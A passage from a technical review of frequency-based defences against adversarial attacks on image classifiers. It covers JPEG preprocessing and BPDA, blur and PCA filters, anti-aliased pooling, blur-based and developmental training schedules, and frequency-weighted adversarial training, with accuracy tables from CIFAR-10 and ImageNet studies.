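Early defences tried to remove the adversarial perturbation before classification. Yin and colleagues recount that several groups proposed JPEG compression for this, on the assumption that perturbations lie in the high frequencies and that JPEG removes those frequencies. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, takes the discrete cosine transform of each block, divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are usually larger for high frequencies, so weak fine detail often rounds to zero. With a step of 20,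 for example, a perturbation that raises a coefficient from 3 to 7 disappears, because both values become 0.

This can work against an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, but one who does can search for perturbations that survive it. Rounding hinders that search because its output stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Attackers usually get around this by compressing the image when computing the prediction, but treating the compression as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this technique in 2018 as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and used it against JPEG compression among other defences.

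Yin and colleagues give a more general reason why removing high frequencies shouldn't stop a worst-case attack. Suppose P is a filter that keeps low frequencies exactly and deletes the rest. If a perturbation δ contains only frequencies that P keeps, then

P(x + δ) = Px + δ

and the network receives the whole perturbation. The defence is therefore only as good as the network's resistance to low-frequency perturbations. In Yin and colleagues' heat maps, an ordinary network was fragile at all but the very lowest frequencies, so they expect an attacker who searches the low band to find errors easily.

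This argument doesn't test JPEG, and heat maps don't measure robust accuracy. A rough calculation suggests how much a filter could help. Suppose an ordinary network is equally sensitive to all 1,024 Fourier coefficients of a 32 × 32 image, and a filter keeps only the central 15 × 15 square, or 225 of them. An L2 attack then needs a perturbation √(1024/225) ≈ 2.1 times as large to change the score by the same amount. For the ordinary ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues tested, the smallest adversarial perturbation averaged 1.34/255 under the L∞ norm. If a similar factor applied under that norm, the filter would raise the average to about 2.9/255, still far below the common budget of 8/255.

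### Fixed blur and principal components

Li and colleagues trained their two filtered networks, both ResNet-18s, with the filter in place from the start. The blur model uses σ = 1.5 pixels, and the PCA model keeps 512 principal components. They chose both settings to give about 90% accuracy on clean images, close to that of the robust networks in their comparison.

The PCA model is based on a version of the margin argument. Natural images vary most along their first principal components, so Li and colleagues expect the decision boundary to be furthest away in those directions. They also assume that a perturbation at right angles to all the retained components contains no useful information, so the network can safely discard it.

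Both filters are linear, so they have exact gradients, and neither relies on the attacker being unaware of it. Li and colleagues ran PGD and a second gradient-based attack through the filter and the network together. They report that this simple preprocessing made the networks about as robust as the more elaborate methods they compared. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, with each attack aiming for one randomly chosen wrong class. The smallest perturbation that leads to *any* wrong class is at most that large, so these averages overstate how much change each network can withstand.

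Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with blurs of σ from 1 to 3 pixels. Raising σ over this range lowers the frequency at which amplitude halves from about 6 cycles per image to 2. Accuracy on corrupted images was highest at intermediate blur, because a weak blur lets more of the corruption through and a strong one also removes information about the class. Clean accuracy fell steadily as σ rose. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, but there they added the blur to a network already trained on sharp images and then trained it further. They note that this network may still have relied partly on the frequencies it used before.

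*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* objects that a fixed filter changes the gradients used in training as well as those an attacker sees. In a linear classifier, for example, if the blur multiplies a grating's amplitude by h, the weight for that grating grows h times as fast, because the weight's gradient is proportional to the input. The blur also multiplies any change an attacker makes to the grating by h, so the classifier's sensitivity to the grating in the original image grows only h² times as fast as it would without the blur. With σ = 1.5, this rate is 25% of the unblurred rate at 0.125 cycles per pixel and 0.4% at 0.25.

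A network that blurs its inputs or features could be more robust because coarse features have larger margins, because it has had too little time to become sensitive to fine features, or because it has less information to fit. Comparing it with an ordinary network can't distinguish between these explanations.

Random front ends raise a more serious problem, because noise can obscure the gradient and make a network look robust. This apparent robustness may disappear when the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Joel Dapello and colleagues built a random front end in 2020 that imitates V1, using added noise and fixed filters tuned to bands of spatial frequency. Li and colleagues think its filters work much like their blur, but they left randomness out of their own models.

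### Current robust-accuracy records

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, is a common scale for comparing the remaining methods. RobustBench ranks networks by this measure and restricts which defences can enter, to exclude those that only make gradients useless to an attacker. All rows below except the last come from its leaderboard.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
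|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial, no extra images | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Adversarial, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
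| ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | Adversarial, with synthetic images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

WideResNets are wider versions of ResNets, and the two numbers in their names give their depth and width. The 94-layer one leads the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The transformer scores higher but isn't on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues trained it for 10,000 epochs in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

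*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different network as the most robust, with a score of 75.28%. That network adds a step called MeanSparse to the leaderboard's leading model. RobustBench lowers its score to 73.10%, below the original model's, because a stronger attack broke more images. The attack used BPDA, the technique that defeats JPEG compression.

Data contributed a great deal to these records. The networks in the third and fourth rows have the same architecture, but the fourth was trained with 50 million synthetic images and newer methods, and its score is more than 13 percentage points higher. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks at this budget had clean accuracy 7.6 points lower, on average, than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

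### The Frequency Preference Control Module

Filtering the image discards detail that the network can't recover. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, filter the feature maps instead. They observed that high-frequency content in a ResNet-18's feature maps builds up with depth and peaks at the end of each stage (a group of layers that share one resolution). An adversarially trained version had less of it throughout. They therefore placed their filtering module near the end of each stage.

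The module takes a feature map x and computes a blurred copy x̂ with a Gaussian filter in the Fourier domain. It then mixes the blurred copy with the remaining detail:

output = αx̂ + (1 − α)(x − x̂)

A small layer calculates a separate weight α, between 0.5 and 1, for each channel. During training, the filter's cut-off falls steadily from one half to one eighth of the spectrum's length, so the network can use nearly all frequencies at first and mainly low ones later. Every step is differentiable, so the module trains with the network and an attacker can still compute gradients through it.

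Rearranging the formula shows how strong the filtering is. If the Gaussian filter passes a share h of the amplitude at some frequency, the module multiplies that amplitude by

(1 − α) + (2α − 1)h

The factor is α at frequency zero, where h = 1, and approaches 1 − α at the highest frequencies. In a trained WideResNet-34-10, the average α was 0.69 in the first stage, 0.70 in the second and 0.77 in the third. The module therefore weakened fine variation without removing it, and weighted the lowest frequencies about 2.2, 2.4 and 3.3 times as heavily as the highest in the three stages.

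Bu and colleagues added the module to three kinds of adversarial training. PGD training is the standard method, TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of predictions under attack, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights as well as its input. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Without the module | With the module |
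|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 85.13%, then 47.42% | 82.90%, then 49.26% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.43%, then 49.55% | 82.12%, then 49.93% |
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.66%, then 50.21% | 82.84%, then 51.28% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 85.32%, then 51.43% | 85.97%, then 51.87% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.72%, then 52.30% | 84.63%, then 52.88% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.57%, then 53.90% | 85.15%, then 55.18% |

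Robust accuracy rose in all six cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain came with a 2.2-point loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the module raised the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 22.37% to 25.19%, but it raised that of a WideResNet-34-10 only from 27.39% to 27.81%. The leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list scores 42.66%.

Differences between training recipes can be as large as these gains. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP, without the module or extra images, at 56.17%, about one percentage point above Bu and colleagues' best AWP result for the same architecture with the module. The two recipes may differ in other ways, such as the loss function, so this doesn't contradict the gains in the table, which come from comparisons within one study. With the much larger WideResNet-70-16, the module and AWP reached 57.62%, but a competing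 method had already reached 57.61% without the module.

Bu and colleagues also varied the strength of the filtering while keeping the cut-off fixed. Lowering the strength from one half to one eighth raised robust accuracy from 49.08% to 50.13% and reduced clean accuracy from 82.56% to 80.32%. A low-frequency explanation would predict this trade-off, but the changes are small.

The test of fixed values of α fits that explanation less well. At α = 0.5, the formula gives half of x at every frequency, so the module does no filtering. The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD.

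| α | Effect on feature maps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Favours high frequencies | 80.01% | 53.19% |
| 0.5 | No filtering | 81.86% | 53.91% |
| 1 | Keeps only the blurred copy | 82.27% | 54.16% |
| Learned | Favours low frequencies | 81.87% | 54.75% |

Going from a strong preference for high frequencies to a pure low-pass filter raised robust accuracy by only one point. The learned weights did best, but they beat the version without filtering by 0.8 points. These networks seem to use TRADES, since the score with learned weights matches that of the TRADES version in the main comparison. If so, the version without filtering was 1.4 points ahead of the 52.53% that TRADES achieved without the module. More than half of the module's apparent benefit would then come from something other than its preference for low frequencies, such as differences in the training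 set-up.

Frequencies in a feature map are also different from frequencies in an image. A unit that detects fine stripes can respond at a steady level across a striped shirt. Its feature map is then smooth, and a low-pass filter leaves it nearly unchanged, although the unit depends on fine detail in the image. Filtering feature maps removes rapid changes in *where* a feature appears, but it doesn't force the network to rely on the coarse layout of the image. Still, Bu and colleagues found that their module reduced the errors caused by random high-frequency noise in the image beyond what adversarial training achieved, while robustness to very low-frequency noise hardly changed.

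Bu and colleagues compare their module with frequency regularization, a method that filters input images during adversarial training. The best version of that method reached 81.09% clean and 54.35% robust accuracy, compared with 85.15% and 55.18% for the module. They suggest that filtering the input caused the lower clean accuracy. However, their network also used AWP, which gave 85.57% clean accuracy without the module, so the module can't account for the higher clean accuracy.

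### How downsampling folds high frequencies into low ones

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times, usually by half along each axis, with stride-2 convolutions or max-pooling. Frequencies too high for the smaller grid reappear as lower ones unless a filter removes them first. This effect, called aliasing, makes a grating with 13 cycles across 32 pixels indistinguishable from one with 3 cycles when only every second pixel is kept.

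To see why, take a grating with k cycles across N pixels, with brightness cos(2πkn/N) at pixel n. Keeping only the even pixels, n = 2m, gives

cos(2πk · 2m/N) = cos(2πkm/(N/2))

Because m is a whole number, replacing k with N/2 − k gives the same values. The fine grating also keeps its full amplitude, apart from whatever the preceding convolution removed. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) suggest that networks might therefore respond to small local disturbances as if they were changes to the whole image. They had previously found less aliasing in the downsampling layers of adversarially trained networks than in those of ordinary networks.

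Blurring a feature map before shrinking it reduces aliasing, and several earlier pooling methods do this. But a practical blur has limited width, so it always lets some high frequencies through.

### Pooling without aliasing

FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling halves the width and height of each feature map and removes every frequency that the smaller grid cannot represent, which prevents aliasing. It takes the Fourier transform of the map, keeps the central half of the spectrum along each axis, and transforms the result back. The operation has no settings to choose and no weights to learn.

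FLC pooling alone had little effect on robustness. Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order, on clean CIFAR-10 images. FLC pooling raised accuracy from 7.15% to 10.00% under PGD with an L∞ budget of only 1/255, and from 6.68% to 11.27% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. They conclude that removing aliasing isn't enough for robustness without adversarial training.

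The method helped much more with single-step adversarial training, which is much faster because it uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead of PGD. Single-step training often suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists FGSM but its accuracy against stronger attacks collapses. Grabinski and colleagues found that aliasing increased when this happened. They compared several pooling methods in PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

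| Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard downsampling | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.00% |
| Standard, training stopped early | 82.88% | 61.71% | 3.76% |
| Blur before downsampling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 0.06% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 5.92% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 36.69% |

Only FLC pooling prevented the collapse. In a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 38.37% under AutoAttack, but early stopping also did fairly well, at 28.54%. On CIFAR-100, none of the networks collapsed, and FLC pooling raised robust accuracy only from 11.13% with standard downsampling to 15.40%. Most of its benefit on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from stabilising a fragile training method.

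Other methods can also stabilise fast adversarial training. RobustBench lists two PreAct ResNet-18 networks from work on this kind of training at 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy, compared with 36.69% for FLC pooling. The first, by Eric Wong and colleagues, has similar clean accuracy to FLC pooling, at 83.34%. FLC pooling compared better on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 using it reached 63.52% clean accuracy and 27.29% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, while Wong and colleagues' network reached 55.62% and 26.24%. A network trained with the slower PGD method still had much higher robust accuracy, at 34.96%.

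The main practical advantage of combining FGSM training with FLC pooling is speed. Each pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 34.5 seconds, compared with 27.3 seconds for FGSM with early stopping, 115.4 for PGD training and 219.4 for TRADES.

After this training, AutoAttack's perturbations for the collapsed network were fine-grained, while those for the FLC network changed the image's overall structure more. But only the FLC network withstood the attack, so the coarser perturbations could result from successful adversarial training and not directly from the pooling. Li and colleagues also distinguish anti-aliasing in general from their blur model. Anti-aliasing is usually meant to keep predictions stable when an image shifts, while preserving as much fine detail as possible. The anti-aliased networks they discuss did worse as corruptions became higher in frequency, like ordinary networks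 and unlike the blur model.

FLC pooling cuts off the spectrum abruptly, which produces ringing, or faint ripples beside sharp edges. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce the ripples with a successor called aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP). Before cropping, ASAP multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that equals 1 at frequency zero and falls towards the edges. The window has fallen to about 0.54 at the crop boundary, so the remaining jump there is roughly half as large. This also weakens the higher frequencies in the range that FLC pooling keeps intact.

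Grabinski and colleagues tested ASAP on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, averaging five training runs per network. The table shows accuracy under APGD, the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

| Network | Standard downsampling | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49% | 74.17% | 75.06% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.36% | 66.30% | 71.24% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 68.75% | 65.95% | 67.98% |
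| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55% | 77.65% | 78.24% |

ASAP beat FLC pooling in all four networks and standard downsampling in three. It also raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 0.2 to 3.2 points over standard downsampling, and lowered clean accuracy only in MobileNet-v2. The attack must have been very weak, since the ordinary networks kept about 70% accuracy, whereas PGD at 1/255 left the ordinary network in the earlier study with 7%. These gains are therefore weak evidence of robustness at the budgets RobustBench uses. Grabinski and colleagues report that, with FGSM training, ASAP also prevents catastrophic overfitting and is consistently more robust to PGD than FLC pooling.

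## Training networks to rely on low frequencies

A network can also learn to favour low frequencies without a built-in filter. Researchers have blurred the training images, scrambled the phases in chosen frequency bands, and added loss terms that discourage sensitivity to fine detail. Unlike a blur layer, these methods don't filter the attacker's gradient. If the perturbations that fool such a network are unusually coarse, it is because training has changed what the network responds to.

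### Mixing blurred and sharp images

The simplest method is to blur some of the training images. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on greyscale ImageNet photographs. They made three versions of each:

- a standard version, trained only on sharp images
- a weak-blur version, trained on 69% sharp images, with a σ of 1 or 2 pixels for most of the rest
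- a strong-blur version, trained on images with a σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, all equally often

The weak-blur mix imitates how often objects are out of focus in everyday vision. In the strong-blur mix, the heaviest blur halves the amplitude at about 5 cycles per image, which leaves little more than the coarse layout.

Blur training made the networks' units prefer lower frequencies, and strong blur had the largest effect. It also made the networks more robust to PGD attacks. With L∞ perturbations of up to 0.001, the strong-blur networks averaged 19.6% accuracy and the standard networks 13.6%. With L2 perturbations of up to 1, the averages were 12.0% for strong blur, 7.1% for weak blur and 4.5% for standard training.

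These gains are small, and the L∞ budget of 0.001 is tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Under a budget of about 0.002, the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the smallest budget in Gavrikov and Keuper's set classified 65% of images correctly. Blur training therefore makes a network slightly harder to attack, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

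Blur training helped more broadly against common corruptions, significantly improving accuracy on 14 of the 19 types in ImageNet-C. Training with strong blur helped with other kinds of blur, pixel noise, JPEG compression and pixelation, but not with fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast.

In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) compared blur-trained networks with 170 people recruited online. They mainly used an AlexNet that sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories. After training with a random half of each batch blurred at σ = 4 pixels, the network recognised blurred images about as well as people did across a wide range of blur strengths. A network trained only on blurred images did well only near the blur strength used in training.

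The mixed network was less like people in other ways. It still did worse on images containing only a narrow band of fine frequencies. It was no better than a standard network when grey squares covered alternate tiles of a picture, although people can usually still recognise the object from its overall arrangement. Its shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when an object has another object's texture, rose only slightly. These results suggest that a network can learn to recognise blurred objects without learning to use global shape as people do. Yoshihara and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks.

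They also tested whether the ability to recognise blurred images transfers between classes. When they left the blurred images of one class out of training, the network recognised 19% of blurred test images from that class, compared with 78% for the other classes and about 6% for random guessing. When they left out the blurred images of eight classes, accuracy on blurred images from those classes was only 5%. Every blurred training image then belonged to one of the other eight classes, so the network may have learned to rule out the missing classes when an image was blurred.

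### Starting with blur and ending with sharp images

Human infants see coarse structure before fine detail, so several groups have trained networks on blurred images first and sharp ones later. If early training shaped the network permanently, it would keep relying on low frequencies even after the switch to sharp images.

Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, tested this with MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They low-pass filtered images at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 cycles per degree, which equal 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles per image under their assumption that each image was 60 degrees wide. The gradual schedule moved to the next cut-off every 100 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set) and ended with unfiltered images. The mixed schedule introduced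 the cut-offs in the same order but kept some images from earlier stages. In its last stage, half the images were unfiltered and an eighth were filtered at each of the four cut-offs.

The gradual network's accuracy on the coarsest images fell to 0% when training moved from the first cut-off to the second, even though the new images contained all the same low frequencies. The mixed network could still recognise the coarsest images, as the table shows.

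| Test images | Trained only on unfiltered images | Mixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |
| Up to 18 | 21% | 48% |
| Up to 30 | 36% | 50% |
| Up to 48 | 48% | 51% |
| Unfiltered | 60% | 51% |

The mixed schedule lowered accuracy on unfiltered images by nine percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to less training on unfiltered images, which the schedule included only in its last stage. Avberšek and colleagues suggest that mixed training might also protect against adversarial examples, but they didn't test this.

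Yoshihara and colleagues got a similar result with AlexNet. They started with a blur of σ = 4 pixels, lowered σ by one pixel every ten epochs and used only sharp images for the last 20 of 60 epochs. The final network recognised blurred images only slightly better than one trained on sharp images throughout. Longer training and different learning rates didn't help. Jang and Tong had earlier found the same loss of blur tolerance in object recognition. However, Yoshihara and colleagues note that training on blurred images before sharp ones does produce lasting blur tolerance in face recognition.

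Other studies report benefits that last after training moves to sharper images. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, start training on heavily blurred images and gradually reduce the blur. They report that this lowered mean corruption error by up to 8.30% on CIFAR-10-C and 4.43% on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, and also improved adversarial robustness. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks on videos of objects without using labels, and found that a blur-to-sharp schedule on its own improved robustness to corruptions.

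These findings may be compatible with the forgetting. The studies that found forgetting tested whether a network could still classify heavily blurred images, which contain almost no fine detail. Corruption benchmarks average over many milder changes that leave some fine detail intact. A network could lose the ability to classify heavily blurred images and still rely slightly less on fine detail than one that never trained on blurred images. However, the evidence favours keeping blurred images in the training set until the end of training if the goal is strong reliance on low frequencies.

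### A schedule for blur, contrast and colour

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, combined blur with two other changes in human vision from birth to age 25. Their "developmental visual diet" changes each training image in three ways:

- **Acuity:** a Gaussian blur that shrinks with simulated age. For 20/600 vision, which resolves one-thirtieth as much detail as normal vision, σ is 4 pixels on an image 100 pixels wide and about 9 on one 224 pixels wide.
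- **Contrast sensitivity:** a threshold that deletes the weakest gratings and falls with age.
- **Colour:** a blend of the greyscale and colour images that becomes more colourful with age.

They mainly trained ResNet-50 networks, on ImageNet and on ecoset, a dataset of everyday object photographs. The version they tested most for robustness advanced by two simulated months per epoch, so 25 years took 150 epochs. Its clean accuracy on ecoset was 4.3 percentage points below an ordinary network's 63.0%, but it was more accurate than the ordinary network under each gradient attack at the largest budget tested, as the next table shows.

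| Attack | Ordinary training | Developmental schedule |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| PGD, L∞ budget 0.001 | 11% | 39% |
| FGM, the L2 version of FGSM, budget 0.3 | 13% | 32% |

The gain under PGD is much larger than the gain from Jang and Tong's strong blur, but the L∞ budget is just as small, so the results don't show whether the network would resist attacks at 4/255. Lu and colleagues also compared their schedule with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks did well under gradient attacks but were less robust to random noise. Lu and colleagues count random noise as a black-box attack, although it isn't optimised against the network. Adversarial training also took 4.6 times as long.

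Blur doesn't seem to be the main reason the schedule works. Lu and colleagues trained networks with different combinations of the three changes and measured shape bias.

| Changes included | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast was also the most helpful single change against adversarial attacks and most corruptions. Acuity and colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression. These comparisons used one trained network per condition, but the difference in shape bias is large.

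This doesn't rule out a low-frequency explanation, because the contrast step also removes mostly high frequencies. It deletes every grating whose power is below

T = P_max · β(1 − C) / max(t/τ, 1)

Here, P_max is the power of the image's strongest component, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the simulated age in months. In the version tested for robustness, β is 0.0001 and τ is 150 months. If an image's power falls exactly as 1/f², a power threshold acts as a low-pass filter, keeping all gratings below some frequency and deleting those above it. For example, if C starts at 0, a 224-pixel image with a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a cut-off of roughly 10 cycles per image, with the mean brightness as its strongest component.

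Real photographs don't follow the power law exactly, so the threshold can keep strong fine stripes and delete a weak coarse gradient. Lu and colleagues think this selectivity explains the effect, since strong low-frequency components show the shape of an object while weak ones look more like uniform texture.

The contrast step may also work better partly because it removes fine detail for longer, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Avberšek and colleagues report that acuity usually matures at 7 to 12 years and contrast sensitivity at 8 to 19. At two months per epoch, that is 42 to 72 epochs for acuity and 48 to 114 for contrast sensitivity. All of Lu and colleagues' networks, including the ordinary ones, also received some randomly blurred images as standard data augmentation, so the acuity schedule had less to add than it would have had in a network trained only on sharp images.

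That constant blur also makes it harder to tell whether the benefit lasts. Shape bias was high after about 20 simulated months and stayed fairly stable up to age 25, by which time the schedule barely altered the images. A network trained without the random blur had a similar shape bias, so the blur isn't necessary for that result, but Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the adversarial tests on that network. After the first 20 simulated months, a network trained with the same changes in random order had a lower shape bias than the one trained in developmental order. Order therefore matters for shape bias, but this doesn't show that it matters for adversarial robustness.

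### Penalising high frequencies in the input gradient

A loss function can target low-frequency reliance more directly. Rémi Bernhard and colleagues have trained networks with frequency constraints, and Krishnamachari and colleagues add a penalty based on their profile of the input gradient. Pₖ is the share of the gradient's power in the ring of gratings with about k cycles per image. For an image N pixels wide, the loss is

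L = L_CE + λ · Σ Pₖ, summed over k > N/6

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cut-off is about 5 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and 37 for 224-pixel images. The penalty depends on a gradient, so each training step needs an extra backward pass through the network. Other versions favour middle or high frequencies, or spread sensitivity evenly across the rings.

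The low-frequency penalty reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% without it to 93.8% at λ = 0.1, 91.1% at 0.2, 87.1% at 0.5 and 84.6% at 1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy further but barely changed the gradient profile. Krishnamachari and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest λ that produces the desired profile, and they mostly used 0.5.

In return, the network became much better at classifying low-pass filtered images. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with cut-offs in cycles per image.

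| Training | Unfiltered | Up to 11 | Up to 7 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Gaussian noise added to images | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 1 | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

The penalised network also relied more on the overall layout of an image. When the researchers cut each test image into four squares and shuffled them, its accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 66.5% for the ordinary network. On 25 ImageNet classes, the penalty reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 points, to 84.4%, and raised accuracy on images filtered at 20 cycles per image from 54.2% to 67.8%. The drop in clean accuracy may have been smaller here because the cut-off was higher, at 37 cycles per image, which still leaves a good deal of detail.

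Krishnamachari and colleagues show that the penalty changes the spectrum of adversarial perturbations, but they don't report accuracy under PGD. Like the profile, the penalty ignores the gradient's overall size, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness. Suppose a network's gradient has a power of 9 above the cut-off and 1 below it, so the penalised share is 0.9. Training could lower this share to 0.1 by raising the low-frequency power to 81, without reducing sensitivity to fine detail. The gradient would then be three times as long, and a small L2 perturbation would need only a third of its former size to have the same effect on the loss.

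In a test with single gratings of L2 norm 4 added to CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy across all frequencies was 31.5% for the ordinary network and 47.5% with the low-frequency penalty. The version that favours middle frequencies did better, at 54.3%, and also had higher clean accuracy, at 90.6%. Gratings aren't optimised attacks, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the strongest preference for low frequencies isn't always the most robust.

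### Weighting adversarial training by frequency

In adversarial training, researchers can choose which frequencies the attack perturbs. Maiya and colleagues split the gradient of the loss into a low half (frequencies 0 to 31 on their scale) and a high half (32 to 63). At each attack step of size α, the perturbation changes by

λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high)

Here, λ is the weight given to the low half, not the strength of a penalty as in the previous method. Where the two signs agree, a pixel moves by the full α. Where they disagree, it moves by (2λ − 1)α in the low-frequency direction, or in the opposite direction if that value is negative. At λ = 0.5, those pixels don't move. For any λ above 0.5, every pixel moves in the low-frequency direction, and the high half only shortens the steps where the signs disagree.

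Maiya and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on each dataset with different values of λ. The L∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet and TinyImageNet. They used "free" adversarial training, a faster method in which each backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation.

On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving low frequencies more weight (a higher λ) generally raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, so λ controls the trade-off between them. However, robust accuracy fell steeply on ImageNet at λ = 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then dropped sharply. Maiya and colleagues explain both drops by the frequencies at which each dataset's networks are vulnerable. ImageNet networks are most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, and a very high λ neglects part of the middle range. CIFAR-10 networks are also vulnerable at high frequencies, which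 a high λ leaves mostly undefended. Instability in the fast training method might also have contributed.

A related experiment trained networks against perturbations confined to a single frequency or band. Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies it was trained against, including low ones. Networks trained against middle- or high-frequency perturbations also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained against low-frequency perturbations resisted attacks over a narrower range.

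Attacking low frequencies during training can make a network rely on them less, because coarse features become less dependable evidence for the class. In the invented two-band example from earlier, the ordinary classifier gives the high band ten times the weight of the low band. Training against a perturbation of 0.25 in the low band alone lowers that band's effective class mean from 1 to 0.75. The best weights become 3 for the low band and 40 for the high band, so the classifier relies even more on fine detail, and its accuracy under an unrestricted attack of the same size falls from 23% to about 11%. Training against the same perturbation in the high band alone makes the high feature useless, so the classifier relies only on the low band and scores 93% under the same unrestricted attack.

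The sharp fall on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations. The gains on ImageNet and TinyImageNet are therefore weak evidence that relying on low frequencies makes a network robust. They may only show that adversarial training works best when it covers the frequencies an attacker would use.

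## Gains and losses under image corruptions

A network that relies on low frequencies tends to be more accurate than an ordinary one on noisy or blurred images and less accurate on foggy or low-contrast ones. We can see why in a linear classifier, whose score shifts by the sum of wₖdₖ when a corruption changes each grating k by dₖ, where wₖ is the grating's weight. Small weights on fine gratings therefore protect the classifier from corruptions that mainly change those gratings. They don't help against corruptions that change coarse gratings, which shift the score even more if the classifier gives coarse gratings extra weight to make up for the detail it ignores.

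### The high-frequency share of a corruption

Yin and colleagues measure how much of a corruption's energy lies at high frequencies. For an image X and its corrupted version C(X), the share is

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Here, H is a high-pass filter. On CIFAR-10, it keeps only gratings that complete at least three cycles along both axes of the image.

This filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, so white noise has a share of 0.71. For an image whose power falls exactly as 1/f², a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel has nearly the same share, about 0.70. Reduced contrast has the same share as the image itself, about 0.27, and a uniform change in brightness has a share of 0.

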